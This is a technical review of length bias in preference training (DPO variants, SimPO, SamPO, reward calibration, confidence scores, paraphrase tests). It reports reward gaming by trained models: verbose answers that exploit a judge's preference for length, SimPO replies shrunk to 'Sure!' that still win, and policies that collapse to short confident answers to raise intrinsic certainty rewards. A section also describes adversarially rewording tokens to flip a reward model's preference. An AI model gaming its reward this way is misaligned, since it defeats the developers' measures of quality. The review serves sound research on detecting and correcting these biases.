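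Length normalization is essential without a reference model. A summed log-probability falls with every token, so when the chosen answer is longer, training has to inflate the probabilities of long texts to make it score higher. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the models produced long, repetitive output. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate (the share of comparisons won against a baseline, adjusted for length) fell from 21.5 to 11.9 percent for a Mistral 7B base model and from 32.1 to 19.1 percent for the instruction-tuned version, below plain DPO's 15.1 and 26.8 percent. Setting γ to zero instead lowered the win rates less, to 16.8 and 30.9 percent.

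A drawback of SimPO's reward is that, unlike LN-DPO's, it includes how predictable the answer was before training. Suppose a person chose answer A in the kettle example, where A's average log-probability is −0.8 and B's is −0.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO's logit is −1.6 and the gradient weight is 0.83, so the pair counts as badly misranked. With the same β, LN-DPO's logit is 0.26 and its weight is 0.44, because training has already raised A's average log-probability more than B's. SimPO's margin is fixed, so it does not adjust for familiarity. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that LN-DPO is similar to SimPO with a margin that varies from pair to pair depending on how the reference model scored the two answers.

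### The 2024 experiments

Park and colleagues tested R-DPO by having GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each model with the dataset's chosen answers. At the same β, the length penalty made no statistically significant difference to the win rate, which rose slightly on the HH dialogues and fell slightly on the TL;DR summaries. This is a respectable result because the penalized models wrote much shorter answers and GPT-4 tends to favor longer ones.

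The larger reported gains come from comparing models matched by length. Penalized models with a small β wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalized models with β = 0.5, and had win rates close to 20 percent higher on HH and close to 15 percent higher on TL;DR. But the matched models also differed in β, and the penalized ones had moved significantly further from the reference model. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can let the policy change more without getting longer answers, but not that the penalty alone improves quality.

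Over two passes through the HH data, with α and β both at 0.1, the penalized model kept improving after ordinary DPO's win rate peaked. It ended with a higher win rate than the ordinary DPO model, answers almost half as long, and less than 40 percent as much KL divergence from the reference model. Park and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained with ordinary DPO quickly learns to write at length, which the judge rewards, and then fails to learn subtler features of the data.

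Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that R-DPO had a small advantage over DPO. Across four Mistral and Llama 3 models, R-DPO's length-controlled win rate ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 2.3 points above it, while SimPO's was 3.8 to 6.4 points above DPO's.

Meng and colleagues' evidence that SimPO exploits length only minimally is mixed. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which was about the same as for the model before preference training. But SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's for only one of the four models, the instruction-tuned Llama 3. For the others they were longer, by up to 26 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Length control raised SimPO's win rate for three of the models but lowered it from 34.8 to 32.1 percent for the instruction-tuned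 Mistral, although Meng and colleagues argue that the rate is consistently higher with length control.

A fair comparison has to take tuning into account, which was the purpose of the study that introduced LN-DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on safety preferences across a wide grid of settings, using roughly 86,000 GPU hours. They tested the models on HH prompts and scored the answers with a separate reward model. This table compares the best run of each method:

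| Measure | DPO | LN-DPO, relative to DPO | SimPO, relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward-model score | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Mean length in tokens | 119.8 | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |
| Win rate against the dataset's chosen answers | 77.1% | +0.8% | +3.1% |

At their best settings, the methods produce answers of nearly equal quality, and normalization mainly makes them shorter. The methods differed more at other settings, where DPO's performance dropped sharply while LN-DPO and SimPO held up better. For a developer who can do only a few training runs, this robustness may matter more than the gain at the best settings. The length advantage was less reliable, since among the best quarter of runs LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO. The study also capped answers at 256 tokens, so its results exclude the worst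 verbosity.

Ahrabian and colleagues recommend LN-DPO over SimPO when straying from the starting model would be costly. SimPO has no term that holds the policy near a reference, and Lu and colleagues' results show how badly that can turn out. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH and TL;DR with several methods and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the model before preference training:

| Method | HH win rate | HH tokens | TL;DR win rate | TL;DR tokens |
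|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.49% | 250.07 | 60.98% | 53.80 |
| R-DPO | 68.95% | 246.28 | 58.13% | 47.34 |
| SimPO | 78.91% | 14.77 | 33.33% | 31.90 |
| SamPO | 82.80% | 112.95 | 65.71% | 69.52 |

SimPO's answers on HH averaged under 15 tokens. In one case, the preferred response offered to provide some links, while the SimPO model replied only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers 79 percent of the time, so the win rate alone would have made the run look successful. On TL;DR, a summarization task that requires some content, SimPO lost two-thirds of its comparisons, and some of its summaries were ungrammatical.

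R-DPO hardly shortened the HH answers here, although it clearly shortened them in Park and colleagues' experiments. The same table lists 246.28 tokens for both R-DPO and another method, so one of the two figures may be an error.

SamPO had the highest win rate of these four methods on both datasets. Its answers on HH were less than half as long as DPO's, but its summaries on TL;DR were 29 percent longer.

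On the larger models that Lu and colleagues trained with UltraFeedback, SamPO's answers were shorter than DPO's and won more often:

- For Tulu2-13B, the average answer fell from 372 tokens to 339, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.0 to 17.6 percent. The averaging variant produced shorter answers still (283 tokens) but won only 14.5 percent.
- For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the average length fell from 422 tokens to 375, and the win rate rose from 23.2 to 32.0 percent. SimPO was close behind at 31.3 percent, with answers of the same length.

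SamPO also largely prevented the collapse caused by training only on pairs whose chosen answer was the shorter one. The average benchmark score was 49.7, the same as before preference training.

Lu and colleagues then used SamPO to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 480,000 preference pairs, and had 30 annotators mark its answers as acceptable or incorrect. On average, 78.2 percent were acceptable, compared with 72.0 percent for DPO. The largest gain was in logical reasoning, from 73.3 to 83.6 percent. This is the best evidence that SamPO improves quality, because the evaluation doesn't rely on a model judge.

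Most of these comparisons test complete methods, so it is hard to tell how much any single component contributes. *RainbowPO* (2024) combines several designs in one objective and adds them one at a time. It tunes the settings greedily, starting with those that affect performance most. This can show that a component helps when added to those already in place. The component's contribution might differ if the order changed, so the result for length normalization is not a general estimate of its benefit.

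### The retest on MultiPref

BA-DPO's experiments, published in September 2026, test R-DPO and SamPO in a setup that neither method's developers designed. They use MultiPref, a public dataset that records which annotator made each judgment. Without ties, it has 30,847 judgments by 227 people. In 59 percent of these, one answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and annotators preferred the longer answer in 73 percent of those cases. The paper trains Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, with three runs per method, and counts the tokens in answers to 300 new prompts.

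A token count shows how far the policy moved but not whether it moved too far, since some of the longer answers may deserve to win. The paper therefore adds a second measure, the held-out gap:

1. For each held-out judgment, subtract the rejected answer's implicit reward from the chosen answer's. A positive difference counts as a correct prediction.
2. Compute the accuracy separately for pairs in which one answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the other and for pairs of more similar length.
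3. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A reward that reflects the annotators' preference for length will predict their votes more accurately when the two answers differ in length than when they don't, which gives a positive gap. If the held-out votes resemble the whole dataset, a reward that always favored the longer answer would be right on 73 percent of the pairs of unequal length, and one that always favored the shorter would be right on 27 percent. In one set of runs on the small model, DPO's accuracy was 64.0 percent on pairs of unequal length and 52.1 percent on the others, a gap of 11.9 percentage points. BA-DPO's accuracies were 52.6 and 51.6 percent.

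In the main results below, "Removed" is the share of the length added by DPO that a method takes away. A negative value means the method's answers are longer than DPO's.

| Method | Tokens (0.5B) | Removed | Gap | Tokens (8B) | Removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | | | 310 | | |
| DPO | 385 | | 0.126 | 378 | | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, single θ | 341 | 45% | 0.019 | 344 | 50% | 0.034 |
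| BA-DPO, shared mean | 335 | 51% | 0.001 | 347 | 46% | 0.046 |
| R-DPO (α = 0.005) | 311 | 77% | −0.040 | 317 | 89% | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 0.088 | 383 | −7% | 0.061 |

R-DPO removed the most length, but its gap is negative on both models. In a comparable run on the small model, it predicted only 46.9 percent of the votes on unequal pairs, so it disagreed with the annotators slightly more than half the time. The paper concludes that R-DPO inverted the bias. With α = 0.02, which the paper gives as the published setting, answers shrank to 138 tokens and accuracy on unequal pairs fell to 28.7 percent, close to the accuracy of always picking the shorter answer.

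A per-token penalty probably overshoots because annotators' preference for the longer answer hardly grew with the difference in length. When the paper varied its definition of a long answer from 1.25 to 3 times the length of its partner, the log-odds of the long answer winning rose only from 0.91 to 1.05. R-DPO's correction grows in proportion to the difference, so a single α can't fit both small and large differences. At α = 0.005, the correction is 0.5 log-odds for a lead of 100 tokens and 2.0 for a lead of 400.

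The retest is less conclusive about whether R-DPO could work with better tuning. It reports results for two values of α, and a value below 0.005 might bring the gap close to zero. BA-DPO is more practical in this respect because it learns the size of the correction, so the developer doesn't have to search for it.

The results for SamPO conflict with most of the 2024 findings. On the small model, SamPO's answers were clearly longer than DPO's, while on the 8-billion-parameter model the difference was within the variation between runs. Lu and colleagues' own TL;DR experiment had already given a similar result. MultiPref's labels, which strongly favor long answers, can explain why SamPO's answers stayed long, but not why they were longer than DPO's.

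BA-DPO removed about half of the added length on both models. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the single θ removed 48 percent, plus or minus 29 points. On the small model, the learned θ settled between 0.77 and 0.81. A value of 0.99 would have attributed every excess win by longer answers to bias, so the method left part of the preference for the policy to learn, though the votes alone aren't enough to determine whether it left the right part.

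A held-out gap near zero shows that the reward no longer depends on length, but a random reward would also have a gap of zero. On pairs of similar length, even DPO's small model predicted votes barely better than chance. The gap also can't replace the on-policy regression, because it measures the reward on answers from the dataset, and the length dependence that Park and colleagues found was strongest on the policy's own answers.

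The retest also doesn't settle which method gives the best answers. The paper scored them with a reward model, and on the larger model the scores rose with answer length, from 4.9 before preference training to 5.7 for R-DPO, 6.1 for BA-DPO, 6.5 for DPO and 6.7 for SamPO. The higher scores may reflect better content or only the reward model's bias toward longer answers.

### When normalization cuts answers short

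Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) describe a problem with dividing by length in *REFA*. They conjecture that, for some coherent texts, the average log-probability per token rises as the text gets longer, because later tokens have more context and are easier to predict. UltraFeedback responses scored by two base models show this trend. Training with a length-normalized loss lowers the average log-probability of rejected answers, and short answers already have a low average. Gupta and colleagues argue that the policy can therefore satisfy the loss by ending bad answers early, without learning what made them bad. They call this the URSLA shortcut.

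The argument has a gap, because the rejected answers in a preference dataset are fixed texts that the policy can't shorten to reduce its loss. It can only change the probabilities of their tokens, including the end-of-sequence token with which a model stops writing. Normalization makes the push on that token stronger in short answers. In the worked pair with β = 5, the push is proportional to 5/100 in the chosen answer and 5/40 in the rejected one, whereas DPO pushes both equally hard. Here the short answer lost, so the main effect is to discourage stopping at 40 tokens. If short answers usually win, normalization encourages early stopping. The shortcut is more plausible when training repeatedly generates new pairs from the current policy, because shortened answers can then enter the data.

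Premature stopping is a risk of SimPO-style training, but not an inevitable one. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, SimPO's 15-token answers on HH look like the predicted failure, but Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's answers were usually longer than DPO's. Meng and colleagues used larger models and tuned SimPO's settings carefully, while Lu and colleagues kept most settings the same across methods.

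The remedy proposed by Gupta and colleagues penalizes the probability of stopping early:

penalty = λ · P(end token at position |y|) · max(0, target length − |y|)

The target is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. On a Mistral 7B model, a larger λ gave longer answers, and a moderate value (0.00005) gave the best balance between length and win rate. The full method, REFA, raised the length-controlled win rate of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model to 49.7 percent, compared with 44.7 percent for SimPO. The stopping penalty may account for only part of this gain, because REFA also learns from several responses per prompt instead of two. Other versions of the penalty shorten answers or steer them toward a token budget.

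A penalty on early stopping brings back some of the length dependence that normalization was supposed to remove. Before using one, a developer can check whether the trained model stops too early by reading its shortest answers and comparing its probability of stopping at early positions with the reference model's.

### Use in released models

The Allen Institute for AI used length-normalized DPO with β = 5 to train Tülu 3, a family of open models released in November 2024. It followed the same recipe for OLMo 2, described in an early 2025 report. Commercial developers seldom publish which training losses they use, so there is no reliable count of how many released models use the method.

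*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) presents length-normalized DPO as a more stable form of DPO that gives shorter answers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) applies the normalized loss to Qwen3.5-4B because its training pairs vary in how closely their lengths match. Some pairs differ only in the name of a software tool and so are nearly equal in length, but in 447 pairs about style the lengths differ, and a summed reward could separate the two answers by length alone. Normalization removes this effect of summing, but if the longer or shorter answers consistently win in those 447 pairs, the model can still learn to prefer that length from the labels.

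## Correcting length when a finished model ranks answers

Developers may use a finished model's probabilities to pick the best of several answers, to label new preference pairs or as a reward for further training. It is too late to change the loss the model was trained with, so they can correct for length only by changing how they compute the score. The usual correction estimates how much of the score comes from length and subtracts it.

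### A small case

Suppose a model scores four answers to the same prompt. Least squares fits the line reward = 0.2 + 0.0092 × length, and the residual is the reward minus the line's prediction:

| Length in tokens | Reward | Predicted from length | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.12 | −0.12 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 2.04 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 2.6 | 2.96 | −0.36 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 3.88 | 0.12 |

The longest answer has the highest reward, but the 200-token answer has the highest residual. Four answers are far too few to estimate the slope reliably. Ranking by residual gives the same order as subtracting 0.0092 per token from each answer's reward. The 200-token answer ranks first for any per-token penalty between 0.008 and 0.014. The longest answer ranks first below that range, and the shortest ranks first above it.

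The regression removes the rise in reward with length whatever its cause, including any real gain in quality. Suppose each extra token adds 0.005 to an answer's quality because longer answers cover more of the question. Adding this back to the residuals gives 0.38, 1.36, 1.14 and 2.12, and the longest answer ranks first again. It ranks first whenever the real effect exceeds 0.0012 per token, or 13 percent of the fitted slope. The rewards and lengths alone can't show whether the real effect is that large.

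### Keeping the real effect of length

*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes that length should not affect the rewards of equally correct answers, a more careful target than making rewards unrelated to length altogether. Math answers suit this test because a model can lengthen a correct solution while keeping it correct. The slope of reward against length across such rewrites would estimate the bias better than the slope across ordinary answers, which also differ in content.

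When quality labels are available, a second regression can estimate how quality itself changes with length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) does this for scores that flag unreliable outputs. It subtracts the trend of uncertainty with length and, for tasks where quality depends on length, adds back the trend of quality with length.

Their measurements show why the second step matters. Uncertainty based on the summed log-probability rose with length, while perplexity, which divides by length, fell, so the division reversed the bias instead of removing it. Translation quality depended little on length. Accuracy on grade-school math problems fell as answers got longer, and summary quality rose slightly.

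To test the correction, Vashurin and colleagues discarded the most uncertain outputs first and measured how well this removed the bad ones, on a scale where 0 is random order and 1 is perfect order. For translations, the correction raised the summed score's result by 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the quality metric, and perplexity's by 0.02 to 0.05. For math, it raised perplexity's result by 0.09 but left the summed score's unchanged. This pattern makes sense because longer math answers were wrong more often, and the summed score already ranked them lower, whereas perplexity ranked them higher. These tests compared outputs for different inputs, so they don't show how well the method picks among several answers to one prompt.

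### Local regression

A single slope assumes that each extra token adds the same amount of reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that in explicit reward models, reward rose steeply with length among short answers, flattened among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly among the longest. A single slope would therefore correct short answers too little and long answers too much.

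Local regression can follow such a curve. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, apply it to rewards that a model has already assigned:

1. For each answer, take the scored answers closest to it in length, such as the nearest third of the dataset.
2. Fit a line to their rewards, giving more weight to answers closer in length.
3. Refit the line a few times, giving less weight to answers whose rewards lie far from it.
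4. Subtract the line's value at the answer's length from the answer's reward.

The method needs no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor. It assumes that the bias changes smoothly with length, that the data has enough answers of every length, and that true quality doesn't depend on length. When quality does depend on length, Huang and colleagues multiply the subtracted trend by a constant, which the user has to choose.

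On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, the method raised the average score of 33 explicit reward models by 2.9 points. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised it by a little over 2. The method also reduced the average absolute rank correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21.

An appendix extends the test to 46 DPO models scored by their implicit rewards. The average gain was smaller (1.6 points), and individual results ranged from a loss of 3.7 to a gain of 9.5. The fixed penalty of 0.001 per character had no effect on most of these models because implicit rewards are usually large by comparison. A simpler version of the method, which subtracts the average reward of answers of similar length, cut one model's score from 71.5 to 49.9. The implicit rewards were also noisier because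 the reference model was not available for every DPO model.

RewardBench probably overstates the benefit. Always choosing the shorter answer gets 60 percent of its pairs right, so the benchmark favors any correction that raises the scores of short answers relative to long ones. For the explicit models, the average gain was in fact largest when Huang and colleagues subtracted 1.4 times the estimated trend. The regression also pools answers to different prompts, which is another weakness.

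Their training experiments used only explicit reward models. Two such models scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a DPO pair for training Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Calibrating the rewards before choosing the pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 points in all four combinations of reward model and trained model. In one combination, the win rate rose from 41.8 to 51.4 percent while the average answer shrank from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. The fixed penalty raised the win rate by 3 to 8 points, so a simple correction can achieve much of the benefit when its size suits the reward model.

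### When a DPO model labels its own answers

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on training with corrected implicit rewards. Its method, DICE, samples 16 answers to each prompt from a DPO model. It uses the answer with the highest implicit reward as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response. It then runs another round of DPO on these pairs, with the current model as the new reference.

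In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. A gap in this direction is unsurprising, since log-ratios tend to grow with length on a policy's own samples. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty from each reward before choosing the pairs:

corrected reward = implicit reward − α · (number of characters)

They search for the α that brings the average length gap closest to zero. At α = 0.023, the gap was −21 characters. The search takes little compute because it only relabels existing answers, whereas tuning the penalty in R-DPO takes a new training run for each value. The search uses no measure of quality, so the penalty will also apply to answers that are longer for a good reason.

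The next table shows how one round of training affects Zephyr 7B, with and without mixing in pairs from the original preference dataset. Win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.

| Training pairs | α | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 12.7% | 10.7% | |
| Self-labeled only | 0 | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| Self-labeled only | 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
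| Self-labeled only | 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |
| Half self-labeled, half original | 0 | 15.9% | 19.1% | 2,600 |
| Half self-labeled, half original | 0.023 | 19.0% | 17.7% | 1,848 |
| Half self-labeled, half original | 0.046 | 14.9% | 10.8% | 1,185 |

Without a penalty, training on self-labeled pairs raised the raw win rate by almost 5 points but the length-controlled rate by less than 1, so most of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. With the tuned penalty, the length-controlled rate rose by 6 points. Doubling the penalty made answers very short and pushed the raw win rate below that of the starting model. In the small case, doubling the penalty of 0.0092 also makes the shortest answer win.

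After two rounds with the tuned penalty and mixed data, the length-controlled win rate reached 20.7 percent for Zephyr and rose from 18.2 to 27.6 percent for a Llama 3 8B model. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement after three rounds.

The implicit reward's labels matched GPT-4o's on 69.8 percent of 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, compared with 62.4 percent for an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data. This suggests that an implicit reward can judge its own model's answers well, although a shared preference for long answers could account for some of the agreement.

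### Long reasoning traces

Summed log-ratios are especially misleading for reasoning problems, where wrong solutions are usually longer than correct ones. *LaSeR* plots 32 traces, and the longer ones tended to finish with higher totals. At the same positive log-ratio per token, a wrong solution of 6,000 tokens gets three times the total of a correct one of 2,000 tokens, so it ranks higher.

*LaSeR* replaces the sum with a single probability at the end of the solution. The developer picks a special token that the model never uses, and whose log-probability at that point is therefore always about the same under the reference model (−23 for the Qwen models in the experiments). The score is

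0.1 × (log-probability of the special token under the policy + 23)

During reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, an extra loss trains this score toward 1 after correct solutions and toward 0 after wrong ones. A score of 1 requires a log-probability of −13, which is a probability of about 2 in a million, so the model still almost never writes the token. At test time, a solution is classified as correct if its score is above 0.5.

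The table gives average F1 scores on math benchmarks. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct solutions and the accuracy on wrong ones. In the first two columns, each model judges its own solutions. In the last column, a 72-billion-parameter reward model judges the solutions of the model trained with LaSeR.

| Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning, judging by prompt | LaSeR | 72B reward model |
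|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker 3B | 51.0 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.2 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 38.8 | 77.6 | 76.8 |

Average accuracy on the problems also rose by 0.5 to 2 points. The score was less reliable outside math, with an F1 between 65 and 70 percent during training on general reasoning questions.

LaSeR trains a new score, so it can't repair the log-ratios of an existing model. Even without the sum, length may still influence the score, because wrong solutions tend to be longer and a model trained to predict correctness may learn to use length as a clue.

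### Confidence as a way to choose among solutions

Other methods use only the model's own confidence and need no reference model. DeepConf computes a confidence value at each token, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on one candidate. It averages these values over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the solution by the lowest average. It can then leave low-scoring solutions out of a majority vote.

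Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this score on 16 solutions to each of 500 math problems, all sampled from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a correct solution outranks a wrong one to the same problem, with 0.5 for random guessing:

| Ranking | MATH500 (competition problems) | GSM8K (grade-school problems) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
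| Shortest solution first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf score with length regressed out | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Mallappa tested a confidence score that averages confidence within windows of a solution and takes the lowest average. Length alone did at least as well as this score, and once Mallappa removed the part that length explained, the score was no better than chance. The window averages don't depend on a solution's length, but their minimum does, because a longer solution has more chances to include a low window. Extending the same MATH500 solutions from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens lowered their scores by 0.74. The drop was only 0.15 after Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which removes the slow drifts in confidence that a long window picks up.

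In this case, correcting for length would make the score useless, because length was the part that predicted correctness. The evidence is limited, since the model was small and only 31 MATH-500 problems had both correct and wrong solutions. But *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) also found length to be a strong signal, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 on MATH-500 across eight models. Length also generally lost more accuracy than the other signals on tasks outside the original domain, so anyone relying on it needs to check it again for each new kind of task.

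Some evidence suggests that confidence carries information beyond length. Self-certainty, a measure of confidence, averages over all positions how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) reports that correct solutions had higher self-certainty from the earliest steps, before total length could matter, though easier questions might explain part of the difference. *CAT* (2026), which uses self-certainty to build preference pairs for shorter reasoning, describes the measure as robust to length. But self-certainty only modestly separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64 on two sets of competition problems and 0.58 on graduate-level science questions.

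### Confidence as a reward

Training on a confidence score is riskier than ranking with it, because the policy can change its answers to raise the score. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems with four confidence scores as rewards: self-certainty, low entropy, the average log-probability of the written tokens, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. All four are averages over the response, so none depends directly on length.

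Responses still collapsed from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 training steps. With a reward based on running the code against tests, they stayed at about 5,300. The entropy reward briefly raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, to 16.6 percent, but accuracy then plateaued or declined under all four rewards, ending at 9.3 percent with self-certainty. Jin and colleagues conclude that shorter responses earned higher certainty scores regardless of the problem's complexity.

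*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* found the opposite trend for perplexity, and so did *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026), where longer responses had higher average log-probabilities. The findings are compatible because a text may become easier to predict as it goes on, while a policy in training can replace a long, uncertain argument with a short, confident answer. Dividing by length can therefore leave a bias in either direction, so the developer has to measure it on the responses that the score will rank.

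### Scoring a fixed reference answer

When the training data includes a correct answer, the software can compute the reward without comparing texts of different lengths. After the model writes its reasoning, the software measures how probable that reasoning makes the correct answer. Every attempt at a prompt is scored on the same answer tokens, so the answer's length can't favor one attempt over another.

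The length of the reference answer still affects how useful the reward is. VeriFree uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. For an answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the product is about 0.00003, which leaves little reward to learn from. *RLPR* (2025) averages the token probabilities instead, which also makes the reward less sensitive to a single token. In its example, the sequences (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) have products that differ fivefold but averages of 0.54 and 0.55. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the summed log-probability, which stays informative for long answers.

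*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs on two 3-billion-parameter models. On math problems with short answers, all of them worked about equally well when the model always chose its most likely next token. On long proofs, the Llama model's perplexity on the reference proofs stayed at 3.62 with VeriFree's reward but fell to 3.04 with the summed log-probability. Dividing that sum by the answer's length made almost no difference (3.06), as expected when all attempts share the same answer.

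However, the length effect reappeared in the reasoning. With the summed log-probability as the reward, the Llama model's reasoning before each proof shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and the model did no better than one trained directly on the proofs without reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter reasoning went with a higher log-probability of the reference answer even before training, so the reward favored shorter reasoning from the start. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made performance worse. On the short-answer problems, the reasoning also shrank at first but then lengthened again.

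The averaged probability can measure correctness well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such rewards, cites an AUROC of about 0.90 against human labels for RLPR on general questions, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model-based one. It also notes that these rewards measure the probability of one particular wording, so they give too little credit to reasoning that leads to a correct paraphrase, a weakness that no length correction can fix.

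## Testing whether an implicit reward follows wording instead of meaning

A developer can measure how much a score depends on exact wording by paraphrasing the answers and checking whether the score still ranks them in the same order. Razin and colleagues ran this test on implicit rewards. In a small artificial dataset, the rankings reversed almost completely. In ordinary preference data, the effect was much milder, and how much of it came from wording is less clear.

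### Running the paraphrase test

The test requires preference pairs held out of training. It also requires an explicit reward model as a control, built from the same language model and the same training pairs as the implicit one.

1. Have a language model rewrite both answers in each pair, keeping the meaning and reusing as few words as possible. Translating both answers also works.
2. Check that the rewrites kept the meaning.
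3. Score the original and rewritten pairs with both reward models. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, with ties counting as half.
4. Count the pairs that each model ranks differently after the rewrite. Accuracy alone can hide these changes, because a pair that goes from right to wrong cancels one that goes from wrong to right.

Razin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the paraphrases. They read 40 of them and accepted 39. The one they rejected answered a prompt with only one correct answer, such as the name of a country, so it could not be reworded. A second model checked all 400 paraphrases and flagged 9 as possibly invalid.

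The control matters because rewriting can lower accuracy for legitimate reasons. If people rejected an answer because it was clumsy, a polished paraphrase of it no longer deserves to lose. Other scoring methods can also be sensitive to wording. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), vision-language models that score a robot's behavior against a written goal gave the same behavior different scores when the goal was paraphrased. Lengths also need checking, since a translation may take more tokens than the original.

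*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a harsher version of the test. The test uses the gradient of the reward difference to find the tokens that most influence the ranking, and GPT-4o rewrites only those tokens, preserving the meaning. This repeats until the preference flips or the process reaches a limit. Because the test searches for failures, its flip rate estimates how easily someone could manipulate the reward, and will be higher than the rate for ordinary paraphrases.

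A different test paraphrases the prompt and leaves the answers unchanged. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) includes this test in a benchmark where each prompt asks for a particular style and one of four answers fits. A reward that ignored the prompt would rank the answers identically under every paraphrase, so a stable ranking means little unless it is also accurate. The benchmark's accuracy figures also provide an independent comparison of explicit and implicit rewards. Both were built from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, and the explicit reward model ranked 62.7 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4 percent for the DPO model's implicit reward.

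### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by working out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of another answer z. Their argument relies on hidden representations, the vectors a language model computes from the text it has read so far. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Razin and colleagues assume that these vectors stay fixed during training, so that only the final layer learns.

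In an explicit reward model, the final layer multiplies the representation of the prompt and full answer, h, by a learned vector. One step changes the reward of z by

η · w · ⟨h(z), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩

η is the learning rate, w is the gradient weight, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The reward of z rises if its representation aligns better with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's. The tokens of z matter only through their effect on the representation, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer should gain along with it.

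An implicit reward has no such vector. Its final layer holds a separate row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and training on "yes" changes the row for "yes" but not the row for "sure". The change in the reward of z is therefore a sum over every pairing of a token a in z with a token b in the chosen answer, minus the same sum for the rejected answer. Each pairing contributes the dot product of the representations of the two preceding contexts, multiplied by a coefficient:

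c = [1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0] − p(a | context of b) − p(b | context of a) + Σᵥ p(v | context of a) · p(v | context of b)

The coefficient is positive when the tokens match. When they differ, it can be negative, especially if each token would be probable in the other's place, as synonyms often are. With a negative coefficient, greater similarity between the contexts lowers z's reward instead of raising it.

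An invented case with one-word answers shows the effect. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "sure" 0.3, "no" 0.2 and "never" 0.1, and training prefers "yes" to "no". For "sure", the coefficient is −0.4 when paired with "yes" and −0.2 when paired with "no", so the net change is −0.4 − (−0.2) = −0.2. In the same units, the four changes are:

| Answer | Role in training | Change in implicit reward |
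|---|---|---|
| yes | chosen | +0.8 |
| sure | unseen | −0.2 |
| never | unseen | −0.2 |
| no | rejected | −1.2 |

"Sure" means nearly the same as the preferred answer, "yes", but its reward falls because raising the probability of "yes" lowers the probability of "sure". The reward for "never" falls by exactly the same amount, so the model has learned nothing about whether "sure" or "never" is better.

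### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove that this indifference persists throughout training in a simplified setting. They assume that

- the hidden representations are fixed,
- every training answer is one token long,
- both kinds of reward model are able to rank the whole training set correctly, and
- training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate.

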